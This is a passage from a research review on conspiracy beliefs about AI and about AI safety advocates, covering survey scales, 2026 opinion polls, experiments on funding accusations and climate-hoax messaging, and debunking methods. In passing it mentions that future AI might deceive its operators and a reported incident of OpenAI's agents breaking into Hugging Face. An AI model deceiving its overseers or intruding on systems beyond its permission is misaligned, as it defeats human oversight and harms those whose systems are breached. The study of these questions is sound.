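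Some of that change may have been sensible. The researchers' description of autonomy raised privacy problems, and someone who has just read that an app works for its developers has reason to think a corporation is using it to collect information. Participants knew only what the researchers told them about ShopWise.

### How much of this is fear?

The researchers thought that autonomy and conflicting interests make AI seem threatening to society, and that people then explain the threat by blaming a plot. Their individual experiments gave mixed support. Perceived threat helped explain the effect of autonomy in the first experiment, the effect of conflicting interests in the second, and both effects in the third.

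They therefore combined the data from all four studies. To estimate how much of autonomy's effect passes through a sense of threat, one multiplies the link between autonomy and threat by the link between threat and conspiracy beliefs:

$$0.150\times 0.562\approx 0.084$$

Autonomy's total link with conspiracy beliefs was about 0.24, so threat carried roughly a third of it. For shared interests the link was negative, and threat carried about 0.12 of a total of 0.20, or three-fifths. (The paper appears to have printed these two results under each other's headings, because the signs agree with its separate studies only if one swaps them.)

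That is decent support for the idea, but the experiments varied only the description of the AI and just measured people's sense of threat. Believing that an app is helping to control society would likely make people feel that society is under threat, so the belief probably causes some of the sense of threat.

### Americans and Chinese

American participants agreed with the conspiracy statements more than Chinese participants did, though nationality accounted for only 2.5% of the variation. The researchers had expected autonomy to worry Americans more, but found no clear difference. Chinese participants cared much more about whose interests the AI served, which accounted for 14.1% of the variation in their answers, compared with 1.3% among Americans. But in a separate check, Chinese participants also showed a better grasp of that part of the description, so they may just have read it more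 carefully.

Chinese participants worried less about online privacy, which helped to explain why they agreed less with the conspiracy statements. Another possible explanation is that people in China are more reluctant to say in a survey that a government might use an app to control society. David Sacks argues that "propaganda money" explains why Americans are less keen on AI than Chinese people are. Zhao and colleagues measured conspiracy beliefs, not overall opinions of AI, but their result shows that the two publics differ in ways unrelated to American philanthropy. The China Scholarship Council, a state body, funded the research through a scholarship, and the team has published its data.

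Zhao's doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, completed in June 2026, added four experiments on the reverse question of whether reading conspiracy theories about AI makes people think of AI as more human. The experiments had 2,201 participants in total. The first found no significant effect, but the other three did. In the last, the effect persisted after people had used an AI, and those who had read a conspiracy theory used more personal pronouns when they talked to it. The two beliefs may reinforce each other, because a person who thinks AI has intentions may find it easier to believe that those intentions are bad.

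### People who suspect plots in general

Some people tend to see secret plots behind events whatever the subject, a trait psychologists call conspiracy mentality. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, tested whether such people also dislike AI. They surveyed 298 Americans through MTurk, an Amazon website for small paid tasks. They measured conspiracy mentality with five statements, including one that the public never hears about many important things that happen in the world.

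Another twelve statements measured attitudes to AI. Half praised it and half criticised it, which is a good design because people who agree with every statement score in the middle.

Participants with a stronger conspiracy mentality had a more negative view of AI (a correlation of −0.22), and the link was just as strong after the researchers allowed for age, gender and eight personality traits. Adding conspiracy mentality to their model raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained by four percentage points, to 14%. Agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, was a slightly stronger predictor, with more agreeable participants viewing AI more favourably. Narcissism and the other "dark" traits in the survey did not predict attitudes to AI.

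A correlation of −0.22 is modest. The average attitude towards AI was 3.60 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.81. Someone whose conspiracy mentality was one standard deviation above average would therefore score about $0.22\times 0.81\approx 0.18$ points lower, at 3.42, which is still slightly favourable. However, MTurk workers use computers all day, and a sample of the whole public might be less favourable.

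It's hard to predict from this how suspicious people would view AI safety advocates. Someone who thinks powerful groups hide things from the public might distrust AI companies and so welcome the advocates' warnings, but might also distrust the warnings after learning that a billionaire's foundation funds them. Mike Adams of Natural News attacks both Anthropic and METR, while Joe Allen of Humans First campaigns alongside the advocates.

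### The AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, set out to build a standard questionnaire for belief in conspiracy theories about AI. They drafted 49 statements in Turkish after looking at such theories on social networks and at earlier studies of people's concerns about AI. Seven experts in language and measurement reviewed the draft. The team dropped five statements on their advice and reworded others.

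In May and June 2024 the team advertised the survey on internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, and 788 people in Turkey answered it. They were 25 years old on average, and just over half were university students. The researchers divided them at random into groups of 423 and 365. They analysed the first group's answers using factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that people tend to answer alike, and removed any statement that fitted none of the sets or more than one. That left 30 statements in five sets, and the second group's answers fitted the same arrangement acceptably well. The team also made a short version with one statement from each set.

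To find out what the scale was measuring, the researchers compared it with three existing questionnaires. One measures general belief in conspiracy theories and includes a statement that someone is concealing evidence of alien contact. Another measures anxiety about AI, including the fear that it will replace human workers. The third measures anomie, a sense that society is breaking down, and includes a statement that ordinary people's lives are getting worse every day. Anomie had the weakest correlation with the whole scale, at 0.38. The table covers general conspiracy belief and anxiety about jobs.

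| Part of the scale | Statements | Correlation with general conspiracy belief | Correlation with anxiety about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 8 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Disinformation | 5 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Human labour and intelligence | 7 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 5 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Relationships and social influence | 5 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Whole scale | 30 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

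Lin and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the scale works, and people who believe in conspiracy theories in general did score higher on it. But every part of the scale was more closely linked to anxiety about jobs than to general conspiracy belief. This suggests that the scale measures ordinary worry about AI at least as much as belief in conspiracies.

The average score was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 4 for the statements about the arms race and about relationships. These scores also suggest that the questionnaire may be measuring something more common than belief in conspiracy theories. Otherwise, most young Turks who answer online surveys are conspiracy theorists about AI. Graduates scored higher (3.75) than people who had stopped at high school (3.51). The sample was too haphazard to say much about Turkey, but the higher scores among graduates are another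 reason to re-examine the questionnaire.

### When a worry counts as a conspiracy belief

Lin and colleagues write that conspiracy theories usually rest on belief in a secret and harmful plan, which is close to Benjamin Dow's definition. However, one of the 49 statements in their first draft, that AI will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans, involves neither a plan nor a secret. The article lists the 30 statements they kept only by codes such as GC5, so readers can't tell whether this one is among them. In their introduction, they also write that fears of AI taking jobs or destroying the human species "have turned into conspiracy theories".

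Many AI researchers hold views of this sort without believing in any plot. More than half of those in the 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Stanciuc reported Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with it. The accusation is that the companies are reckless, not that they intend harm. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe wouldn't agree that AI *will* rule humanity, but might well agree that it will become *capable* of doing so, which would add a point or two to their conspiracy score.

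Zhao and colleagues chose better statements on the whole. One from their first survey was "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity." This describes a plot that a machine is already carrying out, and most AI safety researchers would probably disagree with it. They do worry that some future AI could deceive the people running it, so a respondent thinking of the future might agree with the statement for reasons that have little to do with conspiracy theories.

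Another of Zhao and colleagues' statements is harder to defend as a measure of conspiracy belief. It says that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, in breach of their privacy rights. A privacy lawyer could agree with most of that and cite court cases. The researchers treated all ten statements as one scale because people who agreed with those accusing humans usually agreed with those accusing AI as well (the correlation was 0.78). That makes sense for the general public, but the correlation can't show that the lawyer believes the same thing as someone who thinks AI is already spying on humanity for its own purposes.

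Adding up the answers also hides what a person believes. Suppose someone strongly disagrees with all eight Turkish statements about global control, the part closest to a plot, and strongly agrees with the other 22. The average is

$$\frac{8\times 1+22\times 5}{30}\approx 3.9$$

This is higher than the average respondent's score, although the person has rejected every statement about anyone taking control of the world.

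A high score on these scales can therefore show that someone is more suspicious of AI, or of its owners, than other respondents are, but not that they believe in a secret plan, reason badly, or think AI safety advocates are lying. Lin and colleagues suggest that government staff could use their scale to identify people's conspiracy tendencies and design programmes to stop such theories spreading, but a programme based on these scores could easily end up trying to correct Hubinger's views.

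Researchers could fix much of the problem by asking whether people agree with paired statements, such as "Future AI systems will be able to overrule humans" and "The people building AI secretly intend for it to overrule humans." Only agreement with the second would count as a conspiracy belief. A third statement, that people who warn about AI are secretly working for someone else, would finally measure belief in the accusation against advocates.

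### Plausible and implausible theories

Researchers have found that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to do worse on tests of careful reasoning, but this may not apply to those who believe them about AI safety advocates. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, argue that the finding depends on which theories researchers ask about. Most studies use far-fetched ones, so researchers can't tell whether a person is prone to believe in plots or just in unlikely things.

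They describe experiments from Imhoff's laboratory that separated the two. The team invented several conspiracy theories and asked one group of people how plausible each was. In one that people found plausible, a shadowy organisation called New Horizon uses advanced AI to spread disinformation and influence elections. In one they found implausible, a government stages a terrorist attack on its own railway station before an election.

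A new group then rated their agreement with three plausible and three implausible theories. People who did worse on a test of analytic thinking agreed more with the implausible theories, as did people who were impressed by deep-sounding nonsense. Neither trait was linked to belief in the plausible theories, including those like New Horizon.

The team ran a second study because the plausible stories might have differed from the others in some further way. Participants read about an event with several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy, and then received evidence for either the conspiracy or another explanation. Belief in the conspiracy was linked to being more easily impressed by nonsense and less inclined to rational thinking, but only among people whose evidence pointed away from the conspiracy.

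The stories were fictional and the participants were German, so the results may not carry over exactly to American arguments about AI. Still, the claim that rich donors quietly shape AI policy is much more like New Horizon than like a staged attack on a station. Public grant records support part of it, and there is no good reason to assume that people who believe it are poor thinkers, even if they have gone further than the records allow. This reasoning does not extend to the story of a chip in the vaccine.

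The same research also complicates the Turkish results. Imhoff and Bertlich report that people who scored high on a general conspiracy scale, the longer original of the one Lin and colleagues used, were less supportive of democratic principles. The link disappeared when they controlled for belief in other implausible statements unrelated to plots. The correlation of 0.51 between general conspiracy belief and the AI scale might shrink in the same way, which a new survey could test by including a few such statements.

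Imhoff helped develop the conspiracy mentality questionnaire that Stein and colleagues used, and he had hoped its vaguer wording would avoid the problem. It only partly did, because people with a stronger conspiracy mentality also did somewhat worse on the reasoning tests. He adds that people in corrupt countries tend to score higher, arguably because they are more often right. Readers therefore can't tell from a country's average score whether its people are more gullible than another country's or merely have worse governments.

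### Polls on trust after September 2026

Opinion polls are less subtle than these scales, but they use larger and more representative samples, and several appeared soon after Coxon's resignation and President Trump's "hoax" posts. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A concern this common is a poor sign of conspiracy belief, which is another reason for care with scales that count it as one.

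The figure also puts a rough limit on how many people could agree with Trump. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would hardly be concerned about it, so if people answered consistently, at most about 27% can hold that view. The real share is probably much smaller, because many unconcerned people will just think the danger is unlikely or far away. The limit doesn't apply to the other accusations, because a person can worry about human survival and also believe that AI companies are exploiting the worry to keep out competitors.

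Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for *The Economist* taken from 18 to 21 September, the week after Trump's posts calling the danger from AI a hoax. In the poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, the highest rating offered. Trump may have persuaded some Republicans, but the gap could just as well be older than his posts. Only a comparison with the same question asked in August could settle this.

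*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll from early October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down.

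People want the government to act but don't expect it to do the job well. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a poll in which most Democrats and independents had this doubt, while Republicans were divided. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. This suggests that people don't want AI companies to judge their own safety, although people can want outside checks on companies they trust.

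Low confidence in government may itself encourage conspiracy theories. Zhao also studied natural disasters, using data on 47,816 people in 67 countries, and found more conspiracy belief where the risk of disaster was high and the capacity to cope was low. In an experiment with 451 people, high risk increased conspiracy beliefs, especially when that capacity was low. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), the university's summary of the thesis, concludes that governments can reduce such beliefs by visibly preparing. If fear of AI has a similar effect, such theories are likely to take hold in a country where most people fear AI and few trust the government to control it. That is far from certain, since AI, unlike an earthquake, has owners whom people can suspect.

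Public concern about AI predates the September events, which probably added to it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that trust in AI was low and views of it were worsening. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In January's Fox News poll, 59% of voters said AI was moving too fast, as did 64% of adults in October's Associated Press poll. Differences between the pollsters and the groups they surveyed could easily account for the five-point gap. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

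These figures measure fear of AI and trust in government, which are poor substitutes for trust in the people giving the warnings. Someone can share MIRI's fears without ever having heard of MIRI. Pollsters asking whether people think the warnings are sincere, hype or part of a plot should allow more than one answer, because an executive can believe a warning and also profit from it. They should also ask separately about company leaders, university scientists and campaign groups, because people may well trust a professor who warns of extinction and distrust Sam Altman when he says the same thing.

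## Experiments on accusing the messenger

Polls can't show whether an accusation against AI safety advocates changes anyone's mind, because the people who accept it may have dismissed the warnings already. Testing this requires an experiment that randomly assigns who reads the accusation. Some researchers have tested which dangers of AI worry people most, and a few have varied who delivers a message about AI, but none appears to have published a study in which people read an AI warning and then a claim that the person giving it secretly serves someone else. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, that "virtually no empirical research" existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Its planned experiments would vary the harm described, such as job losses or extinction, but not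 the speaker.

The nearest evidence therefore comes from medicine and climate science, where critics have long accused researchers of being swayed by money. An accusation could lower trust in the speaker, belief in the danger or support for a policy, and these don't always change together. Someone who decides that an AI executive is dishonest could still believe that AI is dangerous, and want stricter rules for the executive's company as a result.

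### Changing who delivers the message

The closest experiment on AI itself is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

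The critical text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the messenger clearly affected only one, how much people preferred a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that swapping one respectable source for another hardly matters, but poor evidence about accusations, because nobody told participants that the scientist was in someone's pay. The critical text also changed beliefs much more than support for regulation. It lowered the environmental rating by 29 points overall, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length.

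*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a representative American survey that also varied the content and source of messages about AI. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. People can judge these topics partly from experience, but they have to rely much more on trust in the forecaster when judging a forecast of catastrophe.

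Only one test, a set of focus groups, used the people at the centre of the accusations as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified.

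Nobody can tell whether the executives were bad messengers, because the firm added a real incident and rewrote other parts of the script when it removed them. It also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. A more useful finding is that participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, most of the support for regulation would remain even if an accuser persuaded people not to believe in the catastrophe.

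Warnings of extinction may not move many people to act in the first place. In message tests with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### Attacking the scientist or the data

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested accusations directly in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They wrote twelve scientific claims that participants were unlikely to have an opinion about. In one, a Dr Martinez reports that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each participant read six of the claims alone and six that were each followed by a different kind of attack. Twelve unrelated items helped disguise the study's purpose.

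The attack on Dr Martinez's data was that his study had no control group. The alleged conflict of interest was that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. Other participants read that he had fabricated data in this study or an earlier one, that his colleagues thought he was sloppy, or that his degree came from a university with very low standards.

Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Their instructions were to judge the truth of the claim, not the scientist. The researchers ran the experiment with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. The table shows how much each attack changed the average rating; negative numbers mean less belief.

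| What participants read | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The study has a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The scientist's degree is from a poor university | −0.07 | −0.07 |

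The first four attacks all reduced belief by a moderate amount, and the differences among them could have been due to chance. The last two had no clear effect. The researchers had expected criticism of the data to reduce belief more than a conflict of interest would, but it didn't. Participants seem to have cared about the scientist's honesty but hardly at all about his competence.

That is a problem for anyone who gives warnings, because an accuser needs to know only who funded them to allege a conflict of interest, which is much easier than alleging a flaw in the evidence.

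The result doesn't show that participants were unreasonable, because a paid consultant's good news about his client's product is weaker evidence than the same news from someone else. But a claim isn't evidence for its opposite just because someone paid for it. Barnes and colleagues can't say whether participants treated the claims that way, because nobody rated them without a scientist's name attached. Participants also had no earlier opinion to defend, heard no reply to the accusation, and had every reason to believe it.

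In real disputes, critics often attack the data and the motive together. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* objects to the claim that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. Of the 738 people who answered an AI Impacts survey, only 162 answered the extinction question, and 81 of those gave 10% or more. The article then says that effective altruist organisations were responsible for the survey. The first objection is a good one, whoever paid for the survey. In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, accusing a scientist of faking the data did no more damage than pointing out a flaw in the data. The results suggest that a single attack may remove most of the trust that can be lost. If so, readers who remember only the part about effective altruism might discount the survey about as much as readers who followed the arithmetic.

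### Who paid, or that anyone paid

Almost all research costs money, so it matters whether people react to the funder or to any mention of funding. Barnes and colleagues describe two studies in which Australians trusted scientists funded by a private company less than those funded by a public university. In another study, Americans were more confident that a new drug was safe when a university had paid for the research than when the drug's manufacturer had. These studies show that the funder's identity matters, but they don't show how mentioning funding affects confidence by itself, because each compared one funder with another.

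A medical experiment included the missing comparison. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or mentioned no funder, at random. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug after a company-funded trial were 0.68 times the odds when no funder appeared, and 0.52 times the odds when the government had paid. Dividing the two gives a comparison of government money with silence:

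$$\frac{0.68}{0.52}\approx 1.3$$

Naming a funder did no harm when the funder had nothing to sell, and may have helped a little. Company funding lowered opinions of the drug even when the trial was well designed.

People may not realise how much the funder sways them. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with a study in which people rated the quality of a researcher's methods as far more important to credibility than the funding source. That study appears to have surveyed scientists, who may really differ from other people. But it also asked people what they thought was important, while Barnes and colleagues measured what changed people's minds.

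How the public reacts to AI safety groups' funding depends largely on whether it sees a donor such as Coefficient Giving as more like a public university or a drug company. Coefficient Giving sells nothing, so the funding might not concern readers, though learning of Dustin Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic might change that.

### Telling people that climate change is a hoax

Conspiracy theories about climate scientists are closer to the AI accusations, because they are about a whole profession deceiving the public. In *The social consequences of conspiracism* (2014), Jolley and Douglas gave some British students an article arguing that climate change is a hoax and that climate scientists just want funding. Others read an article defending the science, and a control group read nothing. The analysis covered 191 students, most of them women. The table gives the averages, and higher numbers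 mean more of what the row describes.

| Measure | Scale | Hoax article | Opposing article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate conspiracy theories | 1 to 7 | 3.23 | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| Disillusionment with climate scientists | 1 to 6 | 2.72 | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Intention to reduce carbon footprint | 1 to 7 | 3.36 | 3.83 | 3.81 |
| Intention to take part in politics | 1 to 7 | 2.62 | 3.17 | 3.14 |

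In every row, the students who had read the hoax article differed clearly from both other groups. They also felt more powerless politically, which statistically explained their lower interest in politics. Their trust in sources of information about climate change did not clearly fall. But the researchers averaged trust across seven sources, including climate scientists, so a loss of trust in the scientists could easily have gone undetected.

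The article made several claims at once, including that temperatures had fallen for four decades after 1940, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the accusation about funding. The researchers also excluded 23 students who had read their assigned article too quickly. They excluded nobody from the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups were a little less comparable than random assignment alone would have made them.

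van der Linden (2015), in *The conspiracy-effect*, used a video. He showed some of 316 American adults two minutes of *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that presents climate change as a fraud. Others watched a United Nations clip urging action, and a control group solved a word puzzle. He then asked what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. The control group's average answer was 70% and the UN group's was 72%, while those who had seen the *Swindle* clip said 61%. (The true figure is about 97%.) Two minutes of film therefore lowered the estimate by nine points.

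Participants could also sign a real petition against global warming, and here the paper's conclusion goes further than its data. It reports that the conspiracy clip cut the odds of signing by 61% compared with the control group, which is an odds ratio of 0.39. But the numbers of people in its table give a different answer. In the conspiracy group 20 people signed and 80 declined, in the control group 30 signed and 83 declined, and in the UN group 38 signed and 59 declined. The odds ratios for the conspiracy group against the control group and the UN group are

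$$\frac{20/80}{30/83}\approx 0.69\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20/80}{38/59}\approx 0.39$$

The published figure matches the comparison with people who had just watched an appeal for action. Signing fell from about 27% in the control group to 20%, a difference that could well be due to chance in a study this small. The evidence for a drop in perceived agreement among scientists is stronger.

A larger, more recent study found neither effect. In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,077 people to four groups. One group read climate conspiracy theories, another read about how climate scientists measure temperature, and the other two received messages meant to protect them against such theories. The groups did not clearly differ in how much agreement they saw among scientists (p = 0.694) or in their intentions to act (p = 0.484).

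Jolley and Douglas found that climate intentions fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. With roughly 270 people in each group, Biddlestone and colleagues would have been very unlikely to miss an effect that big. The two studies used different texts and participants, and by 2025 most people had probably heard the hoax claim many times, so one more article may have told them nothing new. Still, the larger study deserves more weight. *Not that different after all*, a review of the field, acknowledges that the case against climate conspiracy theories rests mainly on correlations, with some support from experiments such as van der Linden's.

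### How much of this applies to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that a specific, believable and unanswered accusation of a conflict of interest reduces belief in an unfamiliar claim. Many people know little about AI safety, much as someone reading about Dr Martinez's foot powder knows little about the product. The evidence that vague stories of a plot reduce belief is weaker, because the climate experiments had conflicting results.

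One large difference is that a conflict of interest doesn't always give a person a reason to issue a warning. Dr Martinez reported good news about a product whose maker paid him, while Jacob Coxon gave bad news about a product that had been making him rich. An accuser has to explain why a person would harm their own employer, and a listener has to assume more to accept the usual explanations (a hidden donor, or a clever plan to shut out rivals) than to accept that a company paid a consultant. The story about shutting out rivals is easier to tell about chief executives, since they still run the companies. Insiders also know things that outsiders don't, and a listener may value their knowledge while doubting their motives.

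Expert disagreement probably makes accusations about AI more damaging. Someone who stops trusting one climate scientist still has thousands of others who agree with that scientist. AI researchers are divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. A person who decides the worried camp is corrupt can move to the other one without rejecting science. Perceived agreement seems to matter for AI, because in the two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people that scientists agreed raised their support for the technology.

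Outside the laboratory, people hear the accusation repeatedly, usually from their own political side. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Trump's followers heard the word "hoax" from Trump himself. Repetition could make the accusation familiar and therefore more believable, or people could stop noticing it. Many of those who hear it most often probably already distrusted the advocates, so it has less room to change their views. Van der Linden found no clear sign that his video affected liberals and conservatives differently, but with only about a hundred people in each group, he could not rule out a sizeable difference.

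The identity of the accuser may matter less than expected. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 participants false news stories with warnings from the social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four types of warning reduced trust in the stories, and the AI's warnings worked only modestly better than the others. The study did not test warnings from a polarizing politician, so it provides little evidence about Trump as an accuser.

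Policy support is the hardest outcome to predict. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans each read a policy argument, and those who were told that an AI had written it were persuaded about as much as everyone else. People can evidently accept an argument whatever they think of its author. Some conspiracy theories might even increase support for regulation. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* separates theories that deny climate change from theories that don't, because the two may have different consequences. Conspiracy theories about AI divide in the same way, since believing that the companies are plotting mass surveillance gives people a reason to want them regulated and believing that the danger is a hoax does not.

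### An experiment that could settle it

All participants except one comparison group would read the same short warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the government should require independent safety tests. The warning would come from a university professor, a researcher who has just left an AI company, or the head of an AI company, chosen at random. All three should be fictional so that the experiment doesn't spread accusations about real people, and the researchers should tell participants this afterwards. The groups would differ in what came with the warning.

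| Group | Warning | What else participants read |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | No | An unrelated article |
| Warning alone | Yes | The speaker's name and job |
| Neutral funder | Yes | A charity with no stake in AI pays for the speaker's campaigning |
| Interested funder | Yes | A company that would profit from the proposed rules pays for it |
| Plot | Yes | The speaker belongs to a secret billionaire scheme, with no evidence given |
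| Criticism | Yes | A flaw in the speaker's argument |

Comparing the two funder groups would show whether people object to money or to a motive. The plot group would show what a bare accusation adds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar comparison between people who received a general warning about a persuasive chatbot and people who also learned its specific motives.

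The researchers should measure trust in the speaker's honesty and knowledge separately, because Barnes and colleagues found very different results when each was attacked. To measure belief, they could ask participants to estimate the percentage chance of a catastrophe and the share of experts who are worried. They could also reuse the Center for AI Safety's sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). On policy, they should ask about both independent testing and a licence that only large companies could afford, because a listener who suspects regulatory capture might accept the first and reject the second. They could also offer participants a real petition to see whether they act on their answers.

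The usual rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives a study an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. For $d=0.2$, half the effect that Jolley and Douglas found on climate intentions, each group needs 400 people. Five kinds of warning text, three speakers and one group without a warning make 16 groups, or 6,400 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their experiments with headlines. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, and at that rate 6,400 would cost around $53,000. Combining the three speakers would leave 1,200 people for each text, enough to detect a difference between Democrats and Republicans of about 0.23 standard deviations in how they react to an accusation.

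The researchers would still learn little about the effect of a year of podcasts and posts by having participants read the accusation once. They could therefore show it to some participants several times over two weeks, from an account on the participants' own political side, and then question everyone again.

The group that reads no warning matters most for interpreting the results. Suppose its members put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average, and people who read only the warning put it at 30%. If people who also read about the alleged plot say 20%, the accusation has cancelled the warning's effect. If they say 12%, they have treated an unproven charge against one speaker as evidence that AI is safe.

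## Experiments on answering the accusations

Psychologists have tested many ways to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but apparently nobody has tried them on the stories about AI safety advocates. For conspiracy theories in general, the average effect is small. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 273 results from 27,996 people and found that interventions lowered belief by 0.16 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, a random person who received an intervention would be less convinced than a random person who didn't about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if interventions had no effect.

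*Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports that checking specific claims, dates and numbers worked better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. Giving people another explanation of the event also seemed to help. Interventions that combined several such features could lower belief by more than 0.3 standard deviations. But 82% of the studies had a high risk of bias, largely because participants who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can guess what the researchers hope to find. Few studies checked whether the effect lasted.

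### Before or after the rumour

Prebunking means warning people about a misleading claim before they encounter it, usually by showing them a weak version along with the reasons it is wrong. It was the most effective approach in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, an earlier review of 25 studies by O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023). The table gives some of the effects they found. A negative number means belief rose.

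| Method | Reduction in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Prebunking with facts | 1.31 |
| A three-month university course on pseudoscience | 1.07 |
| Prebunking that points out faulty logic | 0.91 |
| Factual counterarguments | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Ridicule | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Appeals to empathy | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Calling the claim a "conspiracy theory" | −0.10 to 0.07 |

The two prebunking figures come from a single study, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Biddlestone and colleagues found that an ordinary prebunk did not reduce belief in climate conspiracy theories. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that prebunking made misinformation seem less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more when people received short reminders.

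Prebunking is also easy to counteract. In the study with the largest effects, telling people beforehand that someone would try to change their minds undid much of the benefit. A podcast host could do the same by warning listeners that AI safety advocates will call the story a conspiracy theory.

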